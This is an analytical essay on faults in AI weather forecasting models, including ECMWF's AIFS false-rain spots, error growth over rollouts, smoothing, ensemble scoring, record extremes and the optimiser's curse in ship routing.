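The upgrade prompted the decision to drop the four models but was not the only reason for it. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues call the models increasingly out of date. Aurora and Pangu-Weather do not forecast precipitation, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to newer models that forecast probabilities. Several national weather services now also publish their own AI forecasts. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were dropped even though their forecasts had not got worse in the test. GraphCast and Aurora would have been harder to keep, because someone would have had to fine-tune them again for an analysis with almost no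 history, and perhaps again at the next large upgrade. Anyone can still run the four models from ECMWF's open data, but those data now come from the new cycle, so GraphCast and Aurora will start from the analysis that made their forecasts worse.

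## False rain in ECMWF's AI forecasts

Like the 2026 upgrade, an earlier change in the IFS caused errors in the AIFS's forecasts. In 2025, AIFS Single 1.0, the first version in daily service, forecast rain at scattered points far from any weather system. ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture, which the AIFS receives from the IFS, and retrained the model within months.

### Spots on the map

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a web page for forecast users, describes false rain that built up day after day at single grid points, even under high pressure and without cloud. This made maps of accumulated rainfall look spotty. The excess was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach about 25 mm. At 2 mm a day, a spot that lasted a whole 15-day run would collect 30 mm, enough to cause errors in a program that plans irrigation.

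The false rain seemed always to affect the same points, including one in the Fens, a low-lying farming area in eastern England, and one in southern Mongolia. It did not appear in every run, and when it did, it could fall at the start, in the middle, at the end or throughout. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* also reports artefacts under high ground, but these occur mainly beyond day ten, whereas the false rain could start on the first day. When real rain reached one of the points, the false rain seemed to add to it, though ECMWF notes that this is harder to establish.

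### One cause in each system

Pinnington (2026) gives two causes for what he calls "Rain Pox" in his slides, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. A new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture in the initial conditions, and the AIFS had learned an unphysical relationship between soil moisture and rainfall. AIFS 1.0 was the first version to include soil moisture, which its developers added partly for drought forecasting. The network takes soil moisture for two layers as input and also forecasts it, whereas rainfall is only an output.

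ECMWF's issue page mentions the learned relationship but not the new cycle. ECMWF's *AIFS Single* model card for version 1.1 attributes the false rain to "incorrect soil moisture loss weighting". Both descriptions make it look like a fault of the AI model alone. Pinnington's account probably deserves more weight, since he was one of the model's main developers and the other two descriptions are brief.

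He does not name the cycle, but it was almost certainly 49r1, which was in use from November 2024 to May 2026. That cycle updated the background errors in the soil moisture analysis, according to the ECMWF Newsletter. These errors are the $B$ in the analysis formula, so the update changed the weight given to the measurements. Soils in the new cycle were drier overall, and their moisture varied more from place to place. The greater variation fits a fault at isolated points better than the general drying does.

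If the cycle was 49r1, AIFS 1.0 used the changed soil moisture in its starting conditions from its first day in service, 25 February 2025. Pinnington's slides show the problem appearing after a period of very good performance, but that timing may only reflect when people noticed it.

The IFS had its own soil moisture fault that year. ECMWF (2025) announced that it had made an emergency fix on 14 May and apologised for not telling users sooner. This may well be the correction to the IFS initial conditions that Pinnington lists as part of the repair, because the variable and the year match. But ECMWF did not mention the AIFS or false rain in the announcement, so the connection is unconfirmed.

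The date of the retrained model is also uncertain. ECMWF (2025) says version 1.1 went live on 31 July 2025 with the 06 UTC run, but *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) gives 27 August. The July date is more likely for the start of operational forecasts, because ECMWF names the exact run and the issue page also gives July.

### How wet soil could come to mean rain

Rain wets the soil, and rain that has fallen for the past few hours often continues for the next few. Wet soil is therefore a good predictor of rain even where it does not cause it. Evaporation from wet soil can contribute to later rain, but the main influence runs from rain to soil. A network trained to reduce its error can use wet soil to predict rain whether or not the soil helps cause it.

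A simplified model shows why this can go unnoticed. Let $w$ be the rainfall that the state of the air implies, and let $s$ be the rainfall that one would guess from the soil moisture. Suppose that the network forecasts

$$r = (1-k)\,w + k\,s,$$

where $k$ is its reliance on the soil. As long as the two signs agree, $s = w$ and the forecast is $w$ for every value of $k$. A network that ignores the soil and a network that relies on it heavily get the same score. Now suppose that a new IFS cycle shifts the soil's signal at one point by $d$, so that $s = w + d$. The forecast becomes

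$$r = w + k\,d.$$

With $k = 0.2$ and $d = 10$ mm a day, the network adds 2 mm of false rain a day in both dry and wet weather. It adds none if either $k$ or $d$ is zero, so the false rain requires both the learned link and the changed input.

ECMWF saw the false rain intermittently, whereas a constant $d$ would produce it in every run. One likely reason is that the AIFS also forecasts soil moisture and feeds it back into the next step, so the soil's signal can drift during a run.

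### What the validation covered

Developers normally test a model on data kept out of its training. AIFS 1.0 learned from data up to 2022, and ECMWF's *AIFS Single* model card for version 1.0 compares it with the previous AIFS over 2023 and with the IFS over 2024. Testing on later years stops a network from scoring well by memorising, but Cycle 49r1 was in use for at most the last two of those 24 months. For nearly all of the test period, the relationship between soil and weather came from the older cycles, so the link AIFS had learned would have agreed with the true causes of rain.

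Averaging would have hidden a few bad points in any case. Suppose a test uses 10,000 rain gauges and the forecasts have an RMSE of 5 mm. If the forecasts add 2 mm of false rain at 20 gauges where they would otherwise be exact, the mean squared error rises from 25 to 25.008 and the RMSE from 5 to about 5.0008. False rain with no gauge nearby doesn't affect the score.

ECMWF also looked at individual weather events. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan describe a snowfall on the US Gulf Coast on 21 January 2025, of a kind expected about once in 100 years. The AIFS forecast it accurately four days ahead, which they took as evidence that it had learned a representation of atmospheric physics and was not only reproducing its training data. That seems partly fair, but forecasters choose such cases because something dramatic happened. The cases leave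 out ordinary dry weather, so a model can do well on them and still rely too much on soil moisture.

### Underspecification

In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In one of their experiments, image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on altered pictures, such as pixelated ones.

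In the simplified rain model, the data leave $k$ underspecified because every value fits them perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Only cases in which the soil and the air do not match can determine $k$, such as analyses from a new cycle or test inputs with deliberately altered soil moisture. A developer could change only the soil moisture at a dry point and see whether the AIFS forecasts rain.

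AIFS 1.0 and 1.1 are close to a real example of underspecification. ECMWF found no significant difference in skill between them, yet only version 1.0 produced the spots. They don't exactly match D'Amour's experiment because ECMWF changed a training setting, not just the random numbers. To test whether the original recipe was underspecified in the strict sense, ECMWF could use it to train several models, changing only the random numbers, and run each from the same 49r1 analyses. If only some of the models produced false rain, chance would have helped determine whether the released model did, but if all of them produced it, the cause would lie in the recipe.

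### Correcting the input and the training

Pinnington's two repairs correspond to the two factors in the product $kd$. Correcting the IFS initial conditions reduces $d$ and takes effect in the next forecast, without retraining. The learned link remains, so another change in soil moisture could bring the false rain back. AIFS 1.0 was still running in the months between the emergency fix and version 1.1, so comparing rainfall before and after 14 May could have shown how much the correction achieved. The issue page does not include this comparison.

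ECMWF retrained the model to reduce $k$. The main change was to cut soil moisture's contribution to the loss by a factor of 100, and ECMWF kept the rest of the training set-up as close to the original as possible. Moldovan and colleagues list loss weights of 1 for the upper soil layer and 2 for the lower one in version 1.1, so the weights in AIFS 1.0 were probably about 100 and 200.

The soil moisture weights can't be compared directly with the 0.025 for precipitation, because the two variables have different scales. The developers rescaled precipitation by its usual spread but left soil moisture as a fraction between 0 and 1, which makes its squared errors tiny. Suppose the forecast for the upper soil layer misses by 0.05, for a squared error of 0.0025, while precipitation has a rescaled squared error of 0.5. Precipitation then adds 0.0125 to the loss. Soil moisture adds 0.25 with a weight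 of 100, or 20 times as much as precipitation, and 0.0025 with a weight of 1, or a fifth as much.

ECMWF has linked the false rain to the high weight on soil moisture, but has not identified the steps between them. The AIFS computes all its outputs, including rainfall, from one shared internal state. It is plausible that the heavy penalty for soil moisture errors pushed that state towards whatever best predicts soil moisture, while rainfall had too low a weight to have much influence on it. Moldovan and colleagues give two further reasons for a low weight on soil moisture. ERA5's soil moisture has limited accuracy, and it differs from the soil moisture in the operational analyses that the developers use for fine-tuning.

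ECMWF reports that the spots are gone in version 1.1. Because the set-up changed so little, this is good evidence that the weight mattered, though with only one retrained model the result could be luck. The new version's scorecard adds little evidence of a fix because it covers 2024, and a test on that year would hardly have revealed the fault. A more direct check would be to run both versions from the same uncorrected analyses and compare the rain at the known points.

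The lower weight also doesn't prevent the network from using soil moisture to predict rain. It reduces the penalty for errors in the soil moisture forecast, but soil moisture is still an input. The smaller penalty may also make the soil moisture forecast less accurate. The scorecard wouldn't show this because it doesn't cover soil moisture, so drought forecasters would be the first to notice.

### Limits built into the network

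Version 1.1 also has physical limits built into its last layer. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan describe these limits as a feature of AIFS 1.0, so they were already in place when the false rain appeared and were not part of the repair. They look new in Moldovan and colleagues' paper because it compares version 1.1 with the experimental version 0.2.1, which had no such limits.

The simplest limit replaces negative rainfall values with zero. Another limit keeps related quantities consistent. Convective rain, which comes from rising warm air, is part of total rainfall, so the network predicts what fraction of the total is convective, between 0 and 1, and multiplies that fraction by the total. Similar rules apply to snowfall and to cloud at different heights.

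Some forecasters set negative rainfall values to zero after a model has finished. Applying this limit during training also helps prevent false drizzle. Without the limit, raw outputs of 0.2 and −0.2 at a dry point both have a squared error of 0.04, so training pushes outputs towards exactly zero from both sides. They rarely reach it, and the small positive values that remain appear as drizzle. With the limit, −0.2 counts as zero and has no error, so the network can output any negative number for a dry point.

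Moldovan and colleagues tested this by retraining the revised model without the limit on total rainfall. Its precipitation score for June to August 2023 fell back to about the level of version 0.2.1. The full model's rain forecasts were as good as that version's forecasts with about a day less lead time. When the researchers removed the limit from the finished network to look at its raw output, the values were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain.

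These limits could not stop the false rain. A forecast of 25 mm in the Fens is positive, so the first limit allows it. If the network makes 60% of it convective, the 15 mm of convective rain is consistent with the total, even though the total is wrong. No limit connects rain with cloud, so the network could forecast rain from a clear sky. A rule against that might have helped, but the network could also have satisfied it by adding false cloud.

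The issue page still describes smaller faults. Forecasts sometimes show rain without cloud, or light rain (less than about 0.1 mm in six hours) over deserts such as the Sahara, where it looks impossible.

### Whether the false rain was emergent

The developers chose the weight on soil moisture, a choice that ECMWF now calls incorrect. They did not specify the link that the network learned from that weight, and they did not intend the network to forecast false rain in the Fens.

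It is less clear whether a component showed the behaviour alone. ECMWF reports the spots only for the AIFS, which suggests a fault in one program. But the AIFS seems to have needed the changed soil moisture to produce them, and almost all the data used to train and test it came from earlier cycles. The definition refers to inputs for which a model was both built and tested, and on that reading the false rain counts as emergent, though one could object that ECMWF released AIFS 1.0 after Cycle 49r1 and must have intended it to work with that cycle's analyses. Running AIFS 1.0 from analyses made before November 2024 would test this, since the known points should stay dry if the false rain depends on the changed soil moisture.

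ECMWF's explanation is detailed enough to support a repair. It identifies the variable, the change in the input and the training setting, and the retrained model behaved as the explanation predicts. But ECMWF has not yet explained why the network inferred rain from the soil data in both the Fens, which are drained wetland, and southern Mongolia, which is largely dry steppe and desert.

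## What happens when a weather model is fed its own output

The AIFS feeds its forecasts of soil moisture, temperature, wind and pressure back into its next step. A long forecast made this way, called a rollout, is itself a stack. Its layers are all copies of one network, and an error from the first layer can pass through all the others.

The AIFS takes two states as input. In a ten-day forecast of 40 steps, the first step starts from two analyses, the second from one analysis and one forecast, and the other 38 from forecasts alone. If developers train a network only on single steps, all its training inputs come from reanalyses or analyses, so nearly the whole rollout uses a kind of input that was absent from training.

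### How errors build up

A simple rule shows why accuracy over one step doesn't settle how a long forecast will turn out. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds one unit of new error. Starting from zero error,

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e_n = \frac{a^n-1}{a-1} \quad (a \neq 1).$$

After one step the error is 1 for every value of $a$, so these networks all get the same result on a single-step test. After 40 steps the error is about 9.9 if $a = 0.9$, exactly 40 if $a = 1$, and about 443 if $a = 1.1$.

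Such a test can even favour the wrong network. Suppose one network has $a = 0.9$ and adds 1 unit of error per step, while a second has $a = 1.1$ but adds only 0.5. The second network is more accurate for the first seven steps, or 42 hours, but less accurate after that, and its error reaches about 221 units after ten days.

For real weather, $a$ should be somewhat above 1, because the atmosphere magnifies small differences. Selz and Craig (2023) measured this in ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model. They started several forecasts from states that differed by about as much as the uncertainty in today's analyses. The squared wind differences between the forecasts grew at a rate of 1.7 per day, which multiplies the differences themselves by about 1.24 every six hours. This growth ends once a forecast is no closer to the actual weather than a random day from the same season,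 a limit that the simple rule leaves out. A stable model's error levels off there, but an unstable model goes on to produce temperatures and pressures that no atmosphere could have.

### Long runs that blow up or drift

In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) ran several AI models far beyond ten days. GraphCast and the first FourCastNet blew up, meaning their values grew without limit. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and only the hourly one blew up.

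Pangu-Weather's 6-hour and 24-hour networks and the second version of FourCastNet kept producing maps that looked realistic. The errors appeared only in ten-year averages of the simulated weather. Pangu-Weather had strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero, and FourCastNet's averages were wrong near the poles.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues blame spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns well and fine detail poorly. For a network with one hidden layer, they derive that the training correction for a pattern of wavenumber $k$ (a higher $k$ means finer waves) is roughly proportional to

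$$A(k)\, e^{-\pi k / 2|w|},$$

where $A(k)$ is the remaining error at that scale and $w$ is one of the network's weights. Both factors are small for fine detail. The exponential shrinks as $k$ grows, and $A(k)$ is small because fine waves carry so little energy. In the simplified atmosphere that the researchers used as a test case, the broadest waves had about a million times the power of the finest. Training therefore nearly stops before the network has learned the fine waves, and losing them hardly affects the usual scores. In a rollout, however, small and large eddies interact, so the missing detail gradually distorts the large-scale flow as well.

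Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this the universal cause of such failures, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. GraphCast's shortage of fine detail stayed constant during its run, yet the model still became unstable, for reasons they leave open. The models are also several years old. The researchers' remedy penalises errors in fine waves, steps forward in time more accurately and corrects the spectrum during the run. They report that their own models then ran stably for hundreds of simulated years.

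AIFS ENS has a milder fault of this kind, producing artefacts under high ground after day ten. ECMWF says they are most visible in sea-level pressure and in temperature at the 1000 hPa pressure level, and gives the example of the Andes at 360 hours, or 60 steps into the forecast. The 1000 hPa level is close to sea level, so under the Andes it lies inside the mountains and the temperatures there are extrapolated. This might let errors build up unchecked, but ECMWF is still looking for the cause. Air temperatures inside a mountain have no direct use, but the network takes these values as input at the next step, and a downstream program may use the sea-level pressure.

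### Longer training and fewer steps

One remedy is to train the network on short rollouts, in which it forecasts several steps in a row from its own output and the loss covers all of them. Training then reduces the factor $a$ as well as the new error per step. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), list how many steps developers have used. They trained the second FourCastNet on one step and then on two, fine-tuned Aurora on two, and trained GraphCast on 12, or three days. This was evidently not enough to keep GraphCast stable in the much longer runs of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

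Developers can also reduce the number of steps. A 32-hour forecast with Pangu-Weather uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the hourly network twice, so it takes four steps instead of 32. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps, partly to limit the accumulation of errors. A six-week forecast then takes 42 steps instead of 168 six-hour steps. (ECMWF gives the second figure as around 240, which would correspond to 60 days.) From week two to week six, the model matches the skill of the IFS ensemble and has much smaller systematic errors.

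FuXi, a model from Fudan University, uses separate networks for days one to five, six to ten and eleven to fifteen of the forecast. The later networks learn from the output of the earlier ones, so they can adapt to the kind of error that has built up by then. The drawback is that retraining the first network changes the input of the second.

Chained networks may also produce abrupt jumps in a forecast where one network takes over from another. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, found such jumps in Pangu-Weather's tropical winds at intervals of 3, 6 and 24 hours. The jumps did not seem to harm the later forecast, but they would cause errors in a downstream program that calculates changes over time, such as one that uses a fast fall in pressure as a storm warning. They are an example of emergent behaviour, because networks that each pass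 their own tests can still produce a false pressure drop when combined.

### Why forecasts become too smooth

Training a network on longer forecasts has the side effect of pushing its predictions toward the average of the possible outcomes. More outcomes are possible further ahead, and predicting their average minimises the expected squared error.

Suppose a storm with 60-knot winds is equally likely to hit place A or place B, and the other place will have 20 knots. For a forecast of $f$ knots at A, the expected squared error is

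$$\tfrac{1}{2}(60-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20-f)^2,$$

which is lowest at $f = 40$, where it equals 400. The same holds for B. A forecast that puts the storm at A and calm weather at B is perfect half the time and 40 knots wrong at both places the other half, so its expected squared error is 800. Training therefore favours 40 knots at both places, which is the one outcome that cannot happen.

Once the forecast has merged the two situations, a routing program can't separate them with a wind limit. A program that avoids winds above 45 knots could send a ship through either place. If the shipping line lowered the limit to 35 knots, the program would also reject routes where a steady 40 knots is certain, which the line considers acceptable.

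Pangu-Weather trains on absolute error instead, which favors forecasting the median. If a storm is equally likely to be in either of two places, any wind forecast from 20 to 60 knots does equally well at each. With three equally likely places, the median at each is 20 knots, so the storm disappears from the forecast.

Averaging also removes energy. Kinetic energy per unit of mass is half the squared wind speed, so in the two-place example the real winds average 1,000 (in knots squared), while the forecast of 40 knots has only 800. Researchers can therefore measure smoothing by comparing the energy in waves of different lengths. Selz and Craig did this for forecasts two to three days ahead, with the IFS as the reference. The second FourCastNet had too little energy even in waves 2,000 kilometres long. In most of the other models, the shortage began at wavelengths between 1,000 and 500 kilometres.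 Only GenCast, a probabilistic model from Google DeepMind, had enough energy in waves as short as about 300 kilometres. Most of these models use a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, yet their winds were about as smooth as those of ICON on an 80-kilometre grid.

The loss function is only part of the reason. Selz and Craig also mention the networks' limited capacity and coarser internal grids. Cloud forecasts from AIFS ENS support the grid explanation. That model is not trained on squared error and has much sharper fields than AIFS Single, but ECMWF reports that the features in its cloud maps are closer in size to its internal grid of about one degree. The starting maps, which come from the IFS, don't have this problem.

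### What sharper forecasts cost

Smoothing improves the RMSE even when it adds no information. Let the forecast and the actual weather have standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ around the seasonal average, with a correlation of $r$ between them and no overall bias. Then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2 - 2r\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_o,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma_f = r\,\sigma_o$. The best-scoring forecast therefore varies less than the weather does. With $\sigma_o = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9, typical of an early day, a forecast that varies as much as the weather has an RMSE of 0.447, compared with 0.436 for the best-scoring one. The difference is under 3%. When the correlation has dropped to 0.6, the figures are 0.894 and 0.8, and realistic variation costs about 12%.

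ECMWF accepted a small loss of this kind to get sharper fields in AIFS Single v2. Chantry and colleagues report the loss of skill in both the RMSE and the anomaly correlation (the $r$ above). Enlarging every departure from average by the same factor would not change the correlation, so the formula cannot account for the whole loss. Some of the new detail is probably in the wrong place. Chantry and colleagues still consider the new version more useful.

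Whether a smoother forecast is better depends on the program that uses it. A program with a wind limit of 45 knots needs forecasts that can reach 45 knots, but one that adds up heating demand over a whole country may do better with the smoother forecast because its errors depend on averages.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Probabilistic training avoids the choice between a smooth forecast and a risky one, because the model can produce several different forecasts from the same start. AIFS ENS trains on a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For an outcome $y$ and two independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast distribution, it is

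$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|.$$

The second term rewards spread. If every ensemble member forecasts 40 knots at A, the score is 20 whatever happens. If every member puts the storm at A, the score is 0 or 40, which averages 20. If half the members forecast 60 knots and half 20, the score is 20 − 10 = 10. The routing program can then avoid any place where, say, a tenth of the members forecast more than 45 knots. If it uses the ensemble average instead, its input is again 40 knots at both places.

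However, a score for one place at a time can miss errors in how the weather at different places is related. Suppose half the members have a storm at A and half, chosen independently, have one at B. The score at each place would still be 10, but a quarter of the members would have no storm at all. For a ship that has to pass both places, the forecast risk would be 75% when the true risk is 100%. FourCastNet 3 adds a score for wave patterns over the whole globe, which encourages realistic links between places.

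*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also handle energy realistically during a rollout. It compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS ENS 1.0, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and a version of NeuralGCM with the IFS ensemble, for five days from 26 June 2021. NeuralGCM, a Google model, uses a neural network only for processes too small for its physical equations. The other three, which have no physical equations, kept a realistic amount of energy in fine waves, so probabilistic training had largely removed the smoothing. But AIFS ENS and GenCast slowly gained energy at small scales, whereas the IFS lost it.

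Both of those models draw random noise independently for each point, while the other two use noise that varies smoothly from place to place. Chen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the build-up, but the models differ in many other ways, and the test covered only one starting date. The researchers also interpret NeuralGCM's falling energy at small scales as a sign that energy is moving to larger ones, as it should. But that model filters out its finest waves, which would also lower the energy at small scales.

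AIFS ENS has another fault that may come from its place in the stack. ECMWF reports that the ensemble's members differ from each other by more than the typical error of their average, for example in temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 kilometres up) between days two and eight. The ensemble starts from perturbations of the same size as those for the IFS ensemble, and a size that suits a physics model may be too large for the AIFS. ECMWF is considering rescaling the perturbations. A routing program that used too wide an ensemble would plan unnecessary detours.

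### Tiny disturbances that fail to grow

Errors as large as those in today's starting analyses double in about a day. Much smaller errors grow far faster at first, in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it seems to limit detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks, however accurate the starting analysis.

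Selz and Craig's 2023 study compared how small starting differences grow in Pangu-Weather and ICON. They ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, with starting differences reduced to a thousandth of today's uncertainty. The most detailed ICON run, on a 2.5-kilometre grid, took 1.3 million processor-core hours, while each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16. After three days, the squared wind differences in Pangu-Weather had grown only 3.1-fold and were five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON. With starting differences of today's size, the squared wind differences in Pangu-Weather ended up only 1.9 times smaller than in ICON, so the slow growth of very small differences hardly matters for a daily forecast.

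How errors grow would matter to a weather service that used Pangu-Weather to decide how much to invest in better observations. If errors double every day regardless of their size, reducing the starting error a thousandfold adds about ten days of useful forecast, and a second such reduction adds another ten. In ICON, smaller errors grow faster, so each further reduction adds less forecast time. Selz estimates that the butterfly effect takes over when the starting error falls to 10–20% of today's level.

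The 2026 study repeated the experiment with six AI models. Some of them at first seemed to pass.

| Model | Early growth on a graphics processor | Early growth on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Slow | Slow |
| Aurora | Slow | Not tested |
| FourCastNet 2 | Slightly faster | Slow |
| NeuralGCM | Fast | Slow |
| GraphCast | Fastest, closest to ICON | Fast, with differences about five times smaller |
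| GenCast | Slightly faster | Not tested |

The fast growth was numerical noise. It was spread fairly evenly over the map instead of following the rain, and it levelled off at less than a tenth of the physically expected size. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the same network on a different processor. Anyone who had measured only the growth rate would have wrongly concluded that these models reproduce the physics.

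Since models of very different designs all failed, Selz and Craig suspect the training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the missing butterfly effect partly explains why AI forecasts are so good. Reanalyses leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without also learning how they magnify errors.

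They ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks by itself. With the 24-hour network, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, by the common standard of an anomaly correlation above 0.6. With the hourly network, they stayed useful for only 2.0 days, but tiny disturbances grew quickly, much as they do in ICON. This fits the argument, but a simpler explanation is that the hourly network needs 24 times as many layers to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to build up. It also produced more fine-scale variation than is physically possible, and it is the network that became unstable in the long runs of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

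A second experiment deals with this objection better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of the same design on Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale processes. Networks that learned only from the slow variables showed no butterfly effect, even with the shortest time step, so the number of steps cannot have been the cause. Networks that learned from both kinds of variable at the shortest step showed a similar effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The result is convincing for Lorenz 96 and plausibly extends to the atmosphere, but nobody can check this by training a global model on the missing small scales, because no reanalysis contains them.

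### Record heat, cold and wind

Forecast users have most to lose from smoothing when the weather is extreme. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on events outside their training data. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring grid cells counted separately.

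Across all land areas except Antarctica, the AI models generally had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking weather, the physics forecast had the lower RMSE at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. An emergency plan that starts only when the forecast is two degrees above the old record might never start.

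A test limited to extremes that occurred can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and the physics model still did better. They found the same pattern in data from 2018.

A limit on how far the networks can extrapolate explains the physics model's advantage better than the rollout does, and the rollout is probably not the main cause. The advantage was largest at short lead times, when the AI models had taken only a few steps and smoothing should have been weakest. Chaining networks did affect Pangu-Weather, whose number of forecast records zigzagged with lead time as its 6-hour and 24-hour networks alternated. The three AI models also tended to miss the same events, so checking one against another gives users little protection.

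AI models can predict some unprecedented events. GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because its training data contained similar storms in other regions. Zhang and colleagues tested only models that issue a single forecast, and according to Physics World they are now testing probabilistic ones. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists possible remedies, including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining neural networks with physical equations.

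### Weather dynamics that nobody programmed

Rollouts can also show abilities that nobody specified. Hakim and Masanam put Pangu-Weather through four tests whose outcomes are known from theory and observation. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents it.

They started from a long-term average of the weather, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Left alone, the network would change this average state $\bar{x}$ at the first step. They subtracted that change at every step, so with $N$ for the network and $f$ for any added heating, the state followed

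$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big(N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big) + f.$$

Without a disturbance the atmosphere then stays exactly as it is, and everything that happens afterwards comes from the disturbance.

One test warmed the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. The winds near the heating formed the pattern that theory predicts, and waves spread from there into both hemispheres over 20 days. Another test placed a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific. A storm developed east of the trough, as expected, and smaller storms called polar lows followed. With average summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and the polar lows did not appear.

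In the third, harder test, the researchers lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface in one area by up to 100 metres but left the wind unchanged, an imbalance that the real atmosphere quickly corrects. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. It then sped up and turned clockwise, as expected from the Earth's rotation in the northern hemisphere, and after six hours it was blowing almost along the lines of equal height.

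The fourth test concerned Atlantic hurricanes. Weak areas of low pressure, less than about 5 hPa below normal, did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the starting state, a disturbance that had previously grown into a hurricane died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and Pangu-Weather has no equation for condensation.

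The networks themselves produce the wind adjustment, since it appears within a single step of the 6-hour network. The growth of a hurricane over several days requires the rollout, so the label "emergent" fits it better. Training rewarded only low error and did not target either behaviour.

These tests show that the network responds to causes in roughly the right way, at the right speed and in the right places, but they are qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the four cases and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so nobody knows how far Pangu-Weather's storms differ from those of the IFS or ICON. They also subtracted the drift of the average state at every step, which removed part of the fault that spoils long rollouts. They examined only the network's output, unlike later work on internal features in GraphCast. Chen and colleagues cite a counterexample, a 2024 study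 by Massimo Bonavita which found that AI models represent the balance between wind and pressure poorly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another reason for caution when they trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Friction and mixing destroy information in the real atmosphere, so physical equations blow up when run in reverse. The network, similar in design to Pangu-Weather, made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. It seems to have learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one. This need not conflict with Hakim and Masanam's results, because their tests mostly concern large, slow patterns, which the training data contain in full.

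## What an optimiser does with errors in the predictions it receives

A ship-routing program compares the predicted fuel use of many routes and recommends the route with the lowest figure. Some predictions are low because the route is good, and others because they underestimate the fuel needed. Picking the lowest prediction selects for both, so the ship will on average burn more fuel than predicted, even if the predictions as a whole have no bias.

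### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that ten routes each truly need 100 tonnes of fuel, and that the predictions have independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. Each prediction is as likely to be too high as too low, but all ten are too high only once in 1,024 cases. The lowest of the ten averages

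$$100 - 1.54 \times 5 \approx 92.3 \text{ tonnes},$$

where 1.54 is how far the lowest of ten normal draws lies below their mean, on average, in standard deviations. The ship still burns 100 tonnes. A wider search makes the gap larger without making any route cheaper. The lowest prediction averages 95.8 tonnes with three routes, 87.5 with a hundred and 83.8 with a thousand.

The same thing happens when the routes differ. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of route $i$ and $\hat c_i$ its unbiased prediction. Call the chosen route $j$ and the truly cheapest route $m$. Route $j$ has the lowest prediction, so $\hat c_j$ is never above $\hat c_m$, and on average

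$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c_j] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat c_m] \;=\; c_m \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c_j].$$

The predicted cost of the chosen route is therefore too low on average whenever errors can change which route looks cheapest.

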